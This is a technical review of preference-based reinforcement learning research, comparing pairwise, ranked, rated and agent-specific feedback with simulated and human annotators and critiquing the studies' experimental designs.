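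The experimenter picks a task that already has a reward function and hides that function from the learner. A program answers the queries using the hidden reward's total over each clip, and the training loop otherwise runs as usual. After a fixed number of queries, the experimenter measures the policy's return under the hidden reward, called its *true return*. Most of the tasks come from DeepMind Control Suite, where simulated bodies walk, run or stand, and Meta-World, where a robot arm presses buttons and opens drawers. The usual measure in Meta-World is the success rate.

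A controlled test of query types would change only the question asked, but experiments often also change the loss function, the choice of clips or the timing of the queries. Readers of these papers therefore spend much of their effort separating the effects.

### Imperfect annotators in B-Pref

Early experiments used an annotator who always preferred the clip with the higher return. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, considered this unrealistic and built a benchmark with less perfect ones. Its program answers a query in four steps:

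1. If neither clip's return reaches a threshold, skip the query.
2. If the two returns differ by less than a second threshold, answer "equal".
3. Otherwise, choose a clip with the Bradley-Terry probability, using reliability $\beta$ and multiplying the reward at step $t$ of an $H$-step clip by $\gamma^{H-t}$.
4. Flip the choice with probability $\epsilon$.

A $\gamma$ below 1 makes the annotator short-sighted, so the end of the clip counts most. At the benchmark's value of 0.9, the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry about 65% of the weight. The benchmark simulates one imperfection at a time: random choice with $\beta = 1$, a 10% chance of a flipped answer, short-sightedness, skipping or ties.

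The benchmark paper tested PEBBLE and an on-policy version of Christiano and colleagues' method online, on two walking tasks and two arm tasks, with ten runs each. Both methods did fairly well with the error-free annotator and with those that skipped questions or declared ties. They often did poorly when answers could be wrong, even at $\beta = 1$, where the answers follow exactly the model that the loss function uses. Modeling the noise correctly doesn't restore the information lost to it. If two clips differ by 0.5 in return, the $\beta = 1$ annotator picks the better one only 62% of the time.

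On the harder four-legged task, an annotator who skipped queries or declared ties was more useful than one who gave a strict answer to every query, possibly because a strict answer about two nearly equal clips makes the reward model score them differently without good reason. The number of strict answers is also a poor measure of how useful the feedback is. With 2,000 queries on the same task, choosing the most uncertain pairs produced more ties than other selection methods but still led to higher returns.

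### Ranked lists against pairs

*Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduces SeqRank, which builds a ranking from pairwise questions alone. Each new question reuses a clip from an earlier comparison, so SeqRank can infer further answers by transitivity. If A beats B and B beats C, it infers that A beats C. One version compares each new clip with the previous clip, and the other compares it with the best clip so far.

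Suppose four clips with returns of 2, 5, 1 and 8 arrive in that order. Both versions require three answers from the annotator. Comparing each clip with the previous one shows that 5 beats 2, 5 beats 1 and 8 beats 1, which gives only three pairs. Comparing each clip with the best so far shows that 5 beats 2, 5 beats 1 and 8 beats 5, so 8 must also beat 2 and 1, which gives five pairs. Over many clips in random order, the first version averages about 1.39 pairs per answer and the second about 2.

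SeqRank was an online test on five walking or running tasks and six arm tasks, with 200 to 40,000 labels depending on the task and ten seeds for each. All versions had the same number of pairwise answers. Comparing with the best clip so far beat independent pairs on all eleven tasks:

| Task | Labels | Independent pairs | Against the previous clip | Against the best clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Walk (return) | 400 | 863 | 884 | 908 |
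| Quadruped Walk (return) | 1,000 | 354 | 480 | 729 |
| Hopper Hop (return) | 4,000 | 26 | 37 | 100 |
| Door Open (success, %) | 10,000 | 78 | 77 | 98 |
| Sweep Into (success, %) | 10,000 | 68 | 56 | 88 |
| Hammer (success, %) | 10,000 | 31 | 31 | 49 |

Hwang and colleagues report an average improvement of 29% on the locomotion tasks. This is the gain in total return across those tasks, and over 60% of it comes from Quadruped Walk. Based on the reported standard deviations, the gap exceeds two standard errors only on Quadruped Walk and Hopper Hop. But the same method won all eleven tasks, which would happen only about once in 1,000 tries if the two methods were equally good, so the overall direction is fairly convincing. The version that compares each clip with the previous one did much worse, and barely improved the average on the arm tasks.

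Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, built complete rankings of clips. Their method, LiRE, inserts each new clip into a sorted list by binary search. It compares the clip with one near the middle, then repeats this in the better or worse half until the clip has a place or ties with another. Every comparison counts towards the budget. By default, the program starts a new list after 100 comparisons, because longer lists need more comparisons per clip.

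LiRE's main test used eight robot-arm tasks, 500 or 1,000 labels and six seeds. It was offline, so it can't measure how rankings affect what the policy explores. On a popular offline benchmark, policies can perform well even when the rewards are wrong, because offline algorithms keep policies close to the behavior in the data. Choi and colleagues therefore collected new datasets on which performance depends on the reward.

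With 500 labels, the average success rate was 75%, against 40% for a standard reward model trained on independent pairs. Part of the gap has nothing to do with rankings, because LiRE also replaces the Bradley-Terry formula with

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{R(\sigma^1)}{R(\sigma^1) + R(\sigma^2)},$$

where all rewards are positive. Returns of 4 and 2 now give a probability of 0.67 instead of 0.88, and the probability depends on their ratio instead of their difference. An ablation separates the two changes (success rates in %, 500 labels):

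| Questions and formula | Box-close | Dial-turn | Lever-pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent pairs, Bradley-Terry | 10 | 50 | 51 |
| Lists, Bradley-Terry | 23 | 66 | 58 |
| Independent pairs, ratio | 11 | 77 | 70 |
| Lists, ratio | 52 | 79 | 96 |

Lists added 7 to 16 points under Bradley-Terry. Under the ratio formula, they added 40 points on one task and 2 on another. Lists did not help on a sweeping task, where LiRE reached 78% and a method that selected independent pairs by disagreement reached 94%. Splitting the lists into pairs usually worked better than fitting the Plackett-Luce likelihood to them.

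Lists probably help because they link clips through chains of comparisons, whereas independent pairs share no clips. Consistent with this, a single list built from all 500 answers reached 78% on a button-pressing task, while independent pairs with the same ratio formula reached 37%.

Newer systems haven't generally adopted this. PrefO2O (Wang et al., 2026) still trains on pairs with an indifference option, and its loss gives indifferent answers no weight.

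### Ratings against pairs

White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared pairwise preferences with ratings in two to six classes. They ran each simulated test online ten times, with 1,000 queries on Walker and 2,000 on Quadruped. The simulated annotator divided the possible range of clip returns into equal intervals and rated each clip by the interval its return fell in.

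Their loss scales the predicted returns of the rated clips to lie between 0 and 1. It gives a clip with scaled return $\tilde R$ a probability of belonging to class $i$ proportional to

$$e^{-k(\tilde R - B_i)(\tilde R - B_{i+1})},$$

where $B_i$ and $B_{i+1}$ are the boundaries of the class and $k$ reflects how noisy the ratings are. The product in the exponent is negative only between the boundaries, so the class that contains $\tilde R$ gets the highest probability. The program sets the boundaries so that each class holds as many clips as the annotator put there.

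Ratings could beat pairs on both tasks, but the best number of classes differed. Five or six classes did better than pairs on Walker, while two or three did on Quadruped, where adding more made the results worse. White and colleagues suspect that the evenly spaced intervals caused this decline. Someone with a new task wouldn't know the best number in advance, so the best curve for each task overstates the advantage of ratings.

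This loss pulls every clip in a class towards the middle of that class, even if the clips differ in quality. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) replaced it with one that uses only the order of the classes. The paper's method, R4, draws one clip from each class, ranks the clips by predicted return and averages the squared differences between rank and class. If the annotator put three clips in classes 1, 2 and 0 and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is $(1 + 0 + 1)/3$, about 0.67. R4 uses a smooth approximation to ranking so that the model can be trained on this loss. In an offline test with five seeds, where only the loss differed, R4 led to faster learning or higher final returns than the older loss on all three tasks.

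In the most recent of these tests of ratings against pairs, Kharyal and colleagues ran R4, a rating method, online on six DeepMind Control Suite tasks with five seeds. R4 learned significantly faster than all four baselines on three tasks and reached higher final returns on four. The baselines were three pairwise methods, including PEBBLE, and the older rating method.

That result doesn't isolate the effect of the question type, because R4 also asks more questions early in training and selects clips differently, while the other methods kept their usual settings. The other methods did worse with R4's schedule, and on two of three tasks R4 did about as well without its own schedule and selection method, so these choices may not explain much of the gain. R4's simulated annotator also changes its rating scale during training. It starts with fine distinctions among poor clips and merges those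 ratings once better clips appear, which is a considerable advantage over a fixed scale.

The contrast between ratings and comparisons is also less sharp in R4 than it sounds, because the reward model learns from rankings of clips across classes even though the annotator judges one clip at a time.

### Strength of preference and segment length

Researchers have used graded preferences for years. *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Wong and Lin, 2020) distinguishes absolutely preferred options from weakly preferred ones. Kharyal and colleagues cite a 2021 robotics study by Wilde and colleagues in which graded comparisons outperformed strict ones. Simulation may overstate the benefit of grades, though, because a program with access to both returns can grade their difference without error.

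LiRE offers indirect evidence that finer distinctions help. Choi and colleagues varied the threshold difference below which the annotator called two returns equal. Smaller thresholds improved the results, while doubling the default threshold eliminated LiRE's advantage over independent pairs on the button-pressing task.

The best evidence on segment length still comes from Christiano and colleagues' 2017 online experiments on simulated robots, with 700 simulated labels and five runs per curve. When they replaced clips with single steps, performance fell considerably, and they concluded that matching the original results would take many more comparisons. Longer clips were more useful per clip but less useful per frame. Later studies mostly use one fixed length. White and colleagues use 50 steps, LiRE uses 25, and B-Pref never compares clips of different lengths.

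Simulating annotators with a noisy Bradley-Terry model would also favour long clips automatically, because differences in reward add up over a clip. If one policy earns 0.1 more per step than another, their five-step clips differ by 0.5 and the simulated annotator picks the better one 62% of the time. Their 50-step clips differ by 5, and it picks the better one 99.3% of the time. A person may well become less accurate as clips get longer, because there is more to remember.

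### Speed, final level and stuck runs

A better question could make the policy learn faster, reach higher final performance, or both. SeqRank's published learning curves show both gains when the program compares each new clip with the best one so far. R4 reached higher final performance on four tasks but learned faster on only three, so on at least one task it improved final performance without clearly speeding up learning.

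A low final level might mean that the question type trapped the policy in a local optimum. White and colleagues suggest that pairs make this more likely, because an annotator who sees two bad clips can't say that both are bad. They don't test the idea, and their own method gives reason to doubt it. If every clip is rated "bad", the loss can't distinguish the less bad ones, while a pairwise answer would still show which of two clips is better. R4's finer early classes address this problem. A program could use absolute ratings to decide when to explore more, but White and colleagues' method doesn't.

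SeqRank's results on Door Open hint that comparing with the best clip makes complete failures less common. Independent pairs had an average success rate of 77.9% with a standard deviation of 41.3, almost exactly what two complete failures and eight near-perfect runs would produce. Comparing with the best clip gave 97.8% with a standard deviation of 5.0, which rules out a complete failure. But a difference of two failures in ten runs could easily be chance. Runs can evidently fail with no annotator involved, since training directly on the true reward on Sweep Into gave 88.8% with a standard deviation of 29.9, roughly what one failure in ten runs would produce.

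None of these experiments shows that the query type caused a run to get stuck. A convincing test would start with a stuck policy whose stored experience already contains better behaviour, check that the reward model scores that behaviour too low, and see whether using a different query type on the same clips lets the policy improve. Without such a test, poor exploration is an equally good explanation.

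### What a label costs, and what the program assumes

In all these studies, an equal budget means an equal number of answers. The table shows approximately what 500 answers yield, assuming one unbroken series for SeqRank, five equally common classes for ratings, and no ties in the rankings of four.

| Question | Different clips | Pairs the answers imply |
|---|---|---|
| Independent pairs | 1,000 | 500 |
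| SeqRank, against the previous clip | 501 | 700 |
| SeqRank, against the best clip | 501 | 990 |
| LiRE | 240 | 5,700 |
| Ratings in five classes | 500 | 100,000 |
| Rankings of four clips | 2,000 | 3,000 |

The last column doesn't measure information. LiRE's 5,700 pairs come from 500 answers with three options each, which can carry at most about 790 bits, and one wrong answer can corrupt many pairs. LiRE still performed well when Choi and colleagues flipped up to 30% of the answers at random, but people's mistakes may be less random.

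Whether ratings or pairwise comparisons have the larger budget depends on the unit. Kharyal and colleagues point out that pairs require the annotator to assess twice as many clips for the same number of labels, so R4 won with fewer clips assessed. Measured in bits, however, ratings have the larger budget, since a five-class rating can carry 2.3 bits and a strict pairwise answer only 1.

Complete rankings cause the largest distortion, because studies often count a ranking of $K$ clips as one query. Sorting four clips by pairwise questions takes up to five answers, so 500 rankings may contain as much feedback as 2,500 comparisons. SeqRank and LiRE avoid this by counting every pairwise answer. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, observe that several earlier theoretical guarantees, including those of Zhu and colleagues, don't improve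 with richer feedback such as longer rankings, and can even get worse.

Even with a fairer budget, the experiments would have a more basic problem, because the program derives every answer from a summed reward. A noisy simulated annotator fits the Bradley-Terry model by construction. An error-free one always has transitive preferences, so the answers SeqRank infers are always correct. Ratings agree perfectly with comparisons because both come from the same number. These experiments can therefore show how efficiently an algorithm recovers a known reward from each type of answer, but not which type people give more accurately. An annotator who judges decisions by regret, or whose standards drift as the policy improves, could reverse the ranking.

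## Simulated-annotator experiments with teams of agents

An annotator can judge the team as a whole, leaving the learning algorithm to divide the credit among the agents, or judge each agent individually. Researchers have tried both with simulated annotators, but rarely under conditions similar enough to show which works better.

### Dividing a team judgement by architecture

*Decoding Global Preferences* (Zhu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) introduces MAPT, a reward model that learns only from trajectory-level comparisons. It uses Transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, which learn how strongly each part of an input should affect the others. MAPT connects them in a cascade to capture dependencies between steps and between agents. One aim is to avoid uniform rewards that don't distinguish between agents. The researchers report large improvements on cooperative tasks and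 a learned reward that closely resembles one designed by experts.

The annotator's answers alone can't produce that resemblance, because many divisions of credit fit trajectory-level comparisons equally well. The architecture must favour some divisions over others, and not necessarily the correct ones.

Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025), in *Preference-Guided Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, make the division explicit. Their online method, IMAP, learns for every agent $i$ a value $q_i(s_i,a_i)$ of its own action, given what it observes, and a value $v_i(s_i)$ of its situation. Weighted sums of these give the team's values:

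$$Q = \sum_i w_i\, q_i(s_i,a_i) + w, \qquad V = \sum_i w_i\, v_i(s_i) + w.$$

The reward for a step is the value of the joint action minus the discounted value of the next state, $R = Q - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$. Substituting the sums divides it among the agents:

$$R = \sum_i w_i r_i + (1-\gamma)w, \qquad r_i = q_i(s_i,a_i) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v_i(s_i')].$$

The program fits these functions so that the discounted sum of $R$ over each trajectory predicts the trajectory-level answers under the Bradley-Terry model. This gives the local rewards $r_i$ without asking the annotator about individual agents.

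This form rules out some of the wrong divisions described earlier. Suppose agent 2 observes and does the same things in trajectories X and Y, and only agent 1 behaves differently. Agent 2's share must then be equal in both. The whole difference of 2 in the team's return therefore goes to agent 1, so the trajectory-level comparison also serves as an agent-specific one.

But the form cannot express a bonus for coordination unless agents can observe each other's choices. In the game that pays 10 when both agents choose A, 5 when both choose B and 0 when they differ, each agent would need one score for A and one for B, and the two agents' scores would have to add up to the payoff. No such scores exist, because all four would have to total 15 (the sum of the two matched payoffs) and also 0 (the sum of the two mismatched payoffs).

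### Shared and individual training signals

Bui and colleagues tested IMAP on thirteen tasks, with five runs per task. Nine are fights from SMACv2, a benchmark that uses the strategy game StarCraft II, in which five or ten allied units of one race (Protoss, Terran or Zerg) face up to eleven enemies. The other four come from Multi-Agent MuJoCo, in which several agents each control some of the joints of one simulated robot. The team receives only a final outcome: a win or a loss in the fights, and the total reward in the robot tasks. The simulated annotator prefers the trajectory with the better outcome. The researchers do not report how many comparisons they used.

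The table compares four ways of training on these outcomes. The first trains MAPPO, a standard on-policy algorithm for teams, on the raw outcome. The second fits an ordinary reward model to comparisons and trains MAPPO on its team-level score. The third uses IMAP's reward with one signal for all the agents, and the fourth uses it with a separate signal for each.

| Task | Raw outcome | Ordinary reward model | IMAP, shared signal | IMAP, separate signals |
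|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss, 10 against 10 (wins, %) | 0.0 | 21.4 | 31.7 | 33.6 |
| Terran, 10 against 10 (wins, %) | 23.1 | 28.2 | 36.2 | 38.2 |
| Zerg, 10 against 10 (wins, %) | 10.4 | 21.0 | 26.2 | 27.8 |
| Hopper (return) | 189 | 296 | 296 | 361 |
| Reacher (return) | −489 | −358 | −317 | −182 |
| HalfCheetah (return) | 1,824 | 2,479 | 3,329 | 3,854 |
| Swimmer (return) | 16.3 | 29.8 | 31.9 | 34.0 |

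The gap between the last two columns isolates the effect of dividing credit among the agents. In the fights, it accounts for a quarter or less of IMAP's advantage over the ordinary reward model, and each gap is only about one standard error. In the robot tasks, it accounts for from 38% of the advantage (HalfCheetah) to all of it (Hopper), and the gaps are 2.6 to 4.5 standard errors. This pattern makes sense if separate signals help most when the agents do different things, because a robot's joints have different jobs while the units in a fight do much the same work.

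Bui and colleagues also give a proof that training each agent on its own signal follows the gradient of the team's return. One step assumes that an agent's action does not affect its teammates' signals, but those signals include later rewards and changes in the team's predicted value, which depend on what every agent does. The experiment is therefore better evidence for using separate signals than the theorem is.

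Reuse of episodes is a likelier explanation for the gap between the first two columns than any advantage of comparisons over numerical outcomes as feedback. The annotator derives every comparison from the outcomes, so the comparisons contain no extra information. However, one win in a batch of 100 episodes can form a pair with each of the 99 losses, and the program keeps such pairs in a buffer. MAPPO discards the win after training on that batch.

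A rule that uses only the winner of each fight also cannot rank two losses. At a win rate of 5%, only 9.5% of random pairs contain one win and one loss. Bui and colleagues therefore tried a small language model, Qwen-4B, as the annotator. They gave it a summary of each fight, listing the units' remaining health, the number of deaths and the number of steps, and instructed it to prefer fights that kept allies alive and did more damage to the enemy. Win rates rose in eight of the nine scenarios, by 3.4 percentage points on average across all nine.

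The choice of language model mattered much more than one would expect from that average. Gemma3-270M, a far smaller model, gave win rates of 28% to 33% in the three five-against-five scenarios, 13 to 14 points below the simple win-or-loss rule. IMAP's advantage over the ordinary reward model in those scenarios was 9 to 17 points. A bad annotator can therefore cancel most or all of the benefit of a better algorithm, even when the type of question stays the same.

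*O-MAPL* (2025), an offline method by the same three researchers, also divides trajectory-level comparisons among agents, without fitting a separate reward model. It beat earlier methods on similar tasks, but the researchers acknowledge that it still needs many comparisons. *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (2026) applies comparisons of joint trajectories to teams of language models.

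### Labels for individual boats

*Human Implicit Preference-Based Policy Fine-tuning for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in USV Swarm* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models that learned from team labels with ones that learned from labels for individual boats. Five simulated boats defend an island against five faster attackers, which head straight for it. The researchers first trained a base policy on a hand-written reward. A script written by ChatGPT then used logs of the policy's behaviour to label boats as good or poor by one criterion at a time. Each reward model learned from 10,000 episodes.

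| Criterion | What a good boat does | Accuracy with team labels | Accuracy with boat labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| InCircle | Stays inside its assigned area | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Crossing | Avoids crossing another boat's path dangerously | 80.6% | 99.3% |
| Assignment | Takes one attacker, matched by distance | 84.0% | 94.7% |

Labels for individual boats did better only where the judgement depends on several boats. This supports the idea that such labels help with credit assignment, but the figures are weaker evidence than they look.

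Kim and colleagues call these figures "preference prediction accuracy" and describe no separate test set, so the models may have predicted labels for episodes they had trained on. It is also unclear whether both models had to predict the same thing. If each predicted its own kind of label, the team model may have had the harder task. If both had to tell good boats from poor ones, the researchers tested the team model on a task it had never trained on.

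The amount of feedback probably differed too. Marking five boats in each of 10,000 episodes gives 50,000 labels. If the team-level annotator compared the same episodes two at a time, it gave 5,000 answers. Some of the gap could come from this tenfold difference, and a test with equal numbers of labels would have shown how much.

Another result suggests that budget isn't the only issue. Kim and colleagues retrained the models after making some of the boat labels wrong at random. With 10% of them wrong, accuracy fell to 95.0% on Crossing and 91.0% on Assignment, still well above that of the models trained on team labels with no added errors.

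Kim and colleagues used only boat labels in the policy experiments, dropping team labels because of the reward models' poor accuracy. Fine-tuning raised the share of behaviour that met the criterion from 67.7% to 72.4% on InCircle, from 38.6% to 45.0% on Crossing and from 51.6% to 59.9% on Assignment. The script that provided the labels also measured these improvements. The boats still defended the island successfully in 85% to 90% of episodes.

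These results show that boat labels can improve a policy, but they do not show that boat labels work better than team labels. A reward model that orders 80.6% of pairs correctly might still lead to a decent policy, because reinforcement learning averages over many episodes. The policy might instead exploit the reward model's errors, and then even a model that orders 99.3% correctly could fail on behaviour unlike the base policy's. The researchers collected their data only once, before fine-tuning, so no new labels could correct such errors.

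They also kept the original hand-written reward throughout and added the learned one with a weight $\lambda$. In their tests on InCircle and Assignment, task performance stayed fairly stable for weights up to 5, but at 25 and above the boats never defended the island successfully. The learned reward scores only the criterion it was trained on, so it can adjust an existing policy but not replace the hand-written reward.

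### One annotator for each agent

Mu and colleagues tested MAGPIE, which gives each agent its own annotator. They collected new comparisons throughout training, unlike the boat-swarm researchers. Each annotator is a hand-written rule that scores its agent over two segments and marks the one with the higher total as preferred.

| Task | Agents | What the rules score |
|---|---|---|
| Simple-Spread | Three identical agents that must cover three landmarks | Closeness to the landmarks, with a penalty for collisions |
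| Simple-Speaker-Listener | A stationary speaker that names a landmark and a listener that moves to it | For the speaker, naming the right landmark; for the listener, reaching the one named |
| Simple-Reference | Two agents with different targets and partial information | Closeness to the agent's own target |
| Phone production line | Three agents that set the speed of surface mounting, assembly and testing | Output, with penalties for overflowing buffers and energy costs |

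The first three tasks come from a standard benchmark with simple moving particles, and Mu and colleagues built the fourth, a production line. They used segments of 3, 5 and 10 steps on the particle tasks and 5, 10 and 20 on the production line, with five seeds. Each feedback session used 300 pairs of segments per agent, or 900 answers for a team of three. Two sessions would use 1,800 answers, more than the 1,400 that PEBBLE needed for its whole four-legged walking test.

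As an upper limit, Mu and colleagues trained QMIX, the algorithm MAGPIE uses for its policies, on each task's true reward. MAGPIE learned slightly more slowly than this baseline on Simple-Spread and finished slightly lower. Its results were comparable to the baseline's on the other tasks and on Simple-Spread with the number of agents increased to six. Segment length hardly affected the final returns, although longer segments sped up learning a little on the production line. In an ablation on Simple-Spread, continuous collection of preferences and relabelling of old experience were both essential.

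The close match with the true reward shows that MAGPIE can recover useful rewards from these rules. It is weaker evidence that agent-specific questions are a good way to get feedback, because each rule is already a reward function for one agent, written by someone who knows what that agent should do. An engineer with such rules could train directly on their scores, without comparisons.

The rules also build in the agreement between local and team judgements that MAGPIE's theorems assume. For example, the surface-mounting agent's rule includes the whole line's completion rate and penalises overflow at the assembly stage. An annotator who watched only the surface-mounting machine might reward it for working fast, even when the next machine could not keep up. When Mu and colleagues removed the loss term that encourages agreement, performance was about the same, with slight instability late in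 training, which they explain by saying that their rules make disagreement rare. A test with narrower rules would have shown whether the term helps when annotators ignore their agents' effects on others.

### Coin flips as team labels

Mu and colleagues also compared MAGPIE with two methods that learn from trajectory-level labels, MAPT and a method that fits a single reward model to the whole team. MAGPIE beat both on Simple-Spread, with 5-step segments, and on the production line, with 20-step segments.

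The way Mu and colleagues produced the team labels largely explains the result. When all the agents' rules selected the same segment, the team label did too. When the rules selected different segments, the program chose the team label at random. They meant this random choice to imitate cognitive overload, arguing that someone watching a team battle game has to judge attackers, defenders and supporters at once and easily makes mistakes.

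A coin flip is an extreme model of how people make such judgements, though they may well find them hard. If three agents' preferences are independent, they agree on only a quarter of the pairs. The labels for the other pairs are random, and half of those, or 37.5% of all labels, are wrong. In B-Pref, a 10% error rate was enough to hurt the single-learner methods. The share of random labels should be lower in practice, because agents' preferences are probably not independent. A collision, for example, is bad for both agents involved. The share would rise with the size of the team.

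The rule also ignores how much each agent gained or lost. Suppose two agents each do better by 3 in the second segment and the third does worse by 0.1. The team gains 5.9 in total, so a Bradley-Terry annotator with $\beta = 1$ would choose the second segment 99.7% of the time, whereas the rule in the experiment would choose either segment with equal probability.

A trajectory-level answer is also most useful when the agents' individual preferences disagree. If one stage of the production line gained while another lost, the team's preference shows which change matters more. Separate annotators can't provide that information, because each judges only one agent. When every agent did better in the same segment, the team's preference adds little. The baselines therefore received real answers only when the individual preferences agreed, which is when those answers were least informative.

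MAPT learned from the same labels, so its worse results don't show that its architecture divides credit badly. Mu and colleagues don't state a labelling budget for either baseline. If each baseline received one team label per pair while MAGPIE received one label from each agent's annotator, MAGPIE also had three times as many labels.

A fairer baseline would prefer the segment with the higher total of the three scores, with errors added at a rate measured in people. The experiment supports only the claim that agent-specific comparisons perform better if people who judge teams guess whenever the members' interests conflict.

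### Comparing agents with different roles

Researchers who agree on asking about individual agents still disagree about whether to compare agents with each other. Mu and colleagues object to such comparisons because they depend on the agents having similar roles. In Simple-Speaker-Listener, one agent can only send a signal and the other can only move. If the speaker names the right landmark and the listener reaches it, asking which contributed more seems pointless, since neither could have succeeded without the other. Mu and colleagues conclude that comparisons between unlike agents are meaningless or misleading, and that each agent should be compared only with itself.

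The boat-swarm study shows the appeal of the opposite approach, comparing boats with each other. All five boats have the same equipment and the same job, so a good boat's behavior shows what a poor one could have done. Comparing them within one episode also removes some luck, because they face the same attackers. An agent-specific comparison needs two episodes, and the attackers in this simulation start from random positions, so a boat might look better in one episode only because the attackers came from an easier direction.

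Comparing two agents teaches the reward model something useful about behaviour if the losing agent could have acted like the winner. When the agents can't act alike, as with the speaker and the listener, the model may learn only that one role matters more, which changes the level of each agent's reward but doesn't help either agent choose a better action.

A comparison can be unfair even when the boats have identical equipment. If all the attackers approach from the north, a boat guarding the south may do nothing useful all episode while following a sensible plan. An annotator asked who contributed most would rank it last. Kim and colleagues partly avoid this problem by basing their criteria on whether each boat followed a rule, so an idle boat can still count as good.

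The same approach could make comparisons between agents with different roles less arbitrary. An annotator could mark a speaker as good for naming the right landmark and a listener as poor for going to the wrong one, without deciding whose job matters more. The program would still turn those marks into a comparison, and the reward model could learn only that speakers score higher than listeners from one such episode. Episodes in which the listener did well and the speaker did badly would correct this. If the speaker always did better, the model might never learn to tell a good listener from a bad one.

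Agent-specific comparisons also have drawbacks. MAGPIE needs an annotator for every agent, and it adds up the agents' fitted rewards even though these may be on different scales. Its experiments simulate annotators with rules that never make mistakes, so they don't test how much differences in scale matter when some roles are harder to judge than others.

Mu and colleagues' baselines include no method that compares agents with each other, such as DPM, and Kim and colleagues did not try agent-specific comparisons. Simple-Spread, whose agents are identical, and Simple-Speaker-Listener, whose agents differ, would suit a direct test of the two types of question with the same labelling budget for each.

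## Studies with human annotators

Unlike simulated annotators, people need time to watch, disagree with one another, and may care about things that a task's reward function leaves out.

### Human and simulated labels

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained policies on comparisons from both human contractors and a synthetic oracle. They gave the contractors a one- or two-sentence description of each task and asked them to compare hundreds or thousands of pairs of clips. The average query took 3 to 5 seconds, so each experiment with human feedback needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time.

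On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human answers usually worked slightly less well than 700 simulated ones, and at worst were half as efficient. On seven Atari games, 5,500 human answers often gave results similar to those from 3,300 simulated ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the contractors made mistakes, or that contractors on the same run judged differently. The contractors also worked at irregular times, which may have bunched the labels around a narrow range of behaviour, so part of the gap may come from scheduling rather than poor judgment.

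On two tasks, human answers led to better policies than simulated ones, though each result comes from a single run. Annotators comparing clips of a four-legged robot were told to prefer those in which it stood upright, and this guided learning well. In the racing game Enduro, a policy that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so it learns little from the game's score. Annotators rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the policy trained on their answers beat one trained on the game's score. Scoring annotators by their agreement with the true reward would count some of these helpful answers as errors.

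The researchers also trained a one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which they had no reward function. They answered 900 queries themselves in under an hour.

### Clips, frames and the time an answer takes

The finding that a reward model learns much more from clips than from single frames came from simulated labels, which don't measure human effort. Christiano and colleagues observed how long their human annotators took to compare clips. With short clips, people needed a while just to understand the situation. With longer ones, the time grew roughly linearly with the clip's length. Comparing two short clips was therefore nearly as fast as comparing two still frames, and the researchers used the shortest clips for which the linear pattern held.

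On these figures, single frames are a poor choice because comparing them saves hardly any time and teaches the reward model much less. Whole trajectories take much longer to compare. Christiano and colleagues collected about 100 times as many comparisons of short clips as earlier researchers had collected of whole trajectories, but used less than ten times as much human time, so each comparison must have taken less than a tenth as long on average.

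People often found longer Atari clips easier to compare because they gave more context. In the game Qbert, the policy trained on human feedback never got past the first level, and the researchers suspect that the short clips were confusing.

### Comparing groups of trajectories

The household-robot study, *Promptable Behaviors*, tested whether people give more useful answers when they see several examples of each behaviour. Hwang and colleagues trained the robot's policy beforehand, kept it frozen, and used the answers only to estimate a user's weights on five known objectives: saving time, taking a short path, exploring the house, inspecting objects and staying safe. The study therefore didn't train a reward model online.

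Users gave feedback for five scenarios, such as finding an object at midnight without waking a child. Participants then saw a scenario with two trajectories, one produced for that scenario and one for another, and chose the one that fit the scenario better. The win rate is how often they chose the trajectory produced for that scenario, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Feedback | Trajectories watched | Similarity to experts' weights | Win rate |
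|---|---|---|---|
| 50 comparisons of single trajectories | 100 | 0.358 | 0.552 |
| 25 comparisons of groups of two | 100 | 0.935 | 0.650 |
| 10 comparisons of groups of five | 100 | 0.862 | 0.588 |

Hwang and colleagues report that group comparison was 17.8% more effective than pairwise comparison. This is the relative increase from 0.552 to 0.650, or about ten percentage points. A full round of evaluation has 20 choices (five scenarios, each against the other four), so the gain is about two more correct choices per round. Group comparison needed half as many answers, but people had to watch just as many trajectories. If watching takes most of the time, group comparison saved little human effort but got better results from the same amount of viewing.

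The pairwise result is also suspiciously weak. The similarity in the table is the cosine of the angle between the estimated weights and the experts' weights. If the experts gave one objective 0.6 and the others 0.1 each, as in several examples from the paper, equal weights would score 0.71 without any feedback. The weights estimated from 50 pairwise answers scored half that. They were very lopsided, so the program may often have given the most weight to the wrong objective. With 500 answers, the similarity rose to 0.897.

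Some of the advantage may come from the algorithm rather than the type of question, because the program uses group answers to rule out weights, while for pairwise answers it just fits Bradley-Terry probabilities. Showing people the same groups but fitting their answers in the ordinary way would separate the two effects.

### Rating and comparing the same responses

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested whether people's ratings agree with their comparisons, as simulated ones always do. They used 500 pairs of responses that a language model had written to users' instructions. Thirteen crowd workers rated individual responses from 1 to 7, and thirteen others compared the pairs, with "equal" as an option. Four people judged each item, giving 4,000 ratings and 2,000 comparisons. The work cost about $1,000 at $18 an hour, or no more than 33 seconds per answer on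 average, far longer than people needed for a pair of short video clips.

The researchers combined three people's answers for each item and treated the response with the higher rating as preferred. The table shows the percentage of pairs with each combination of results.

| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: first | Comparison: second |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ratings: equal** | 13.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 |
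| **Ratings: first** | 8.2 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| **Ratings: second** | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.2 |

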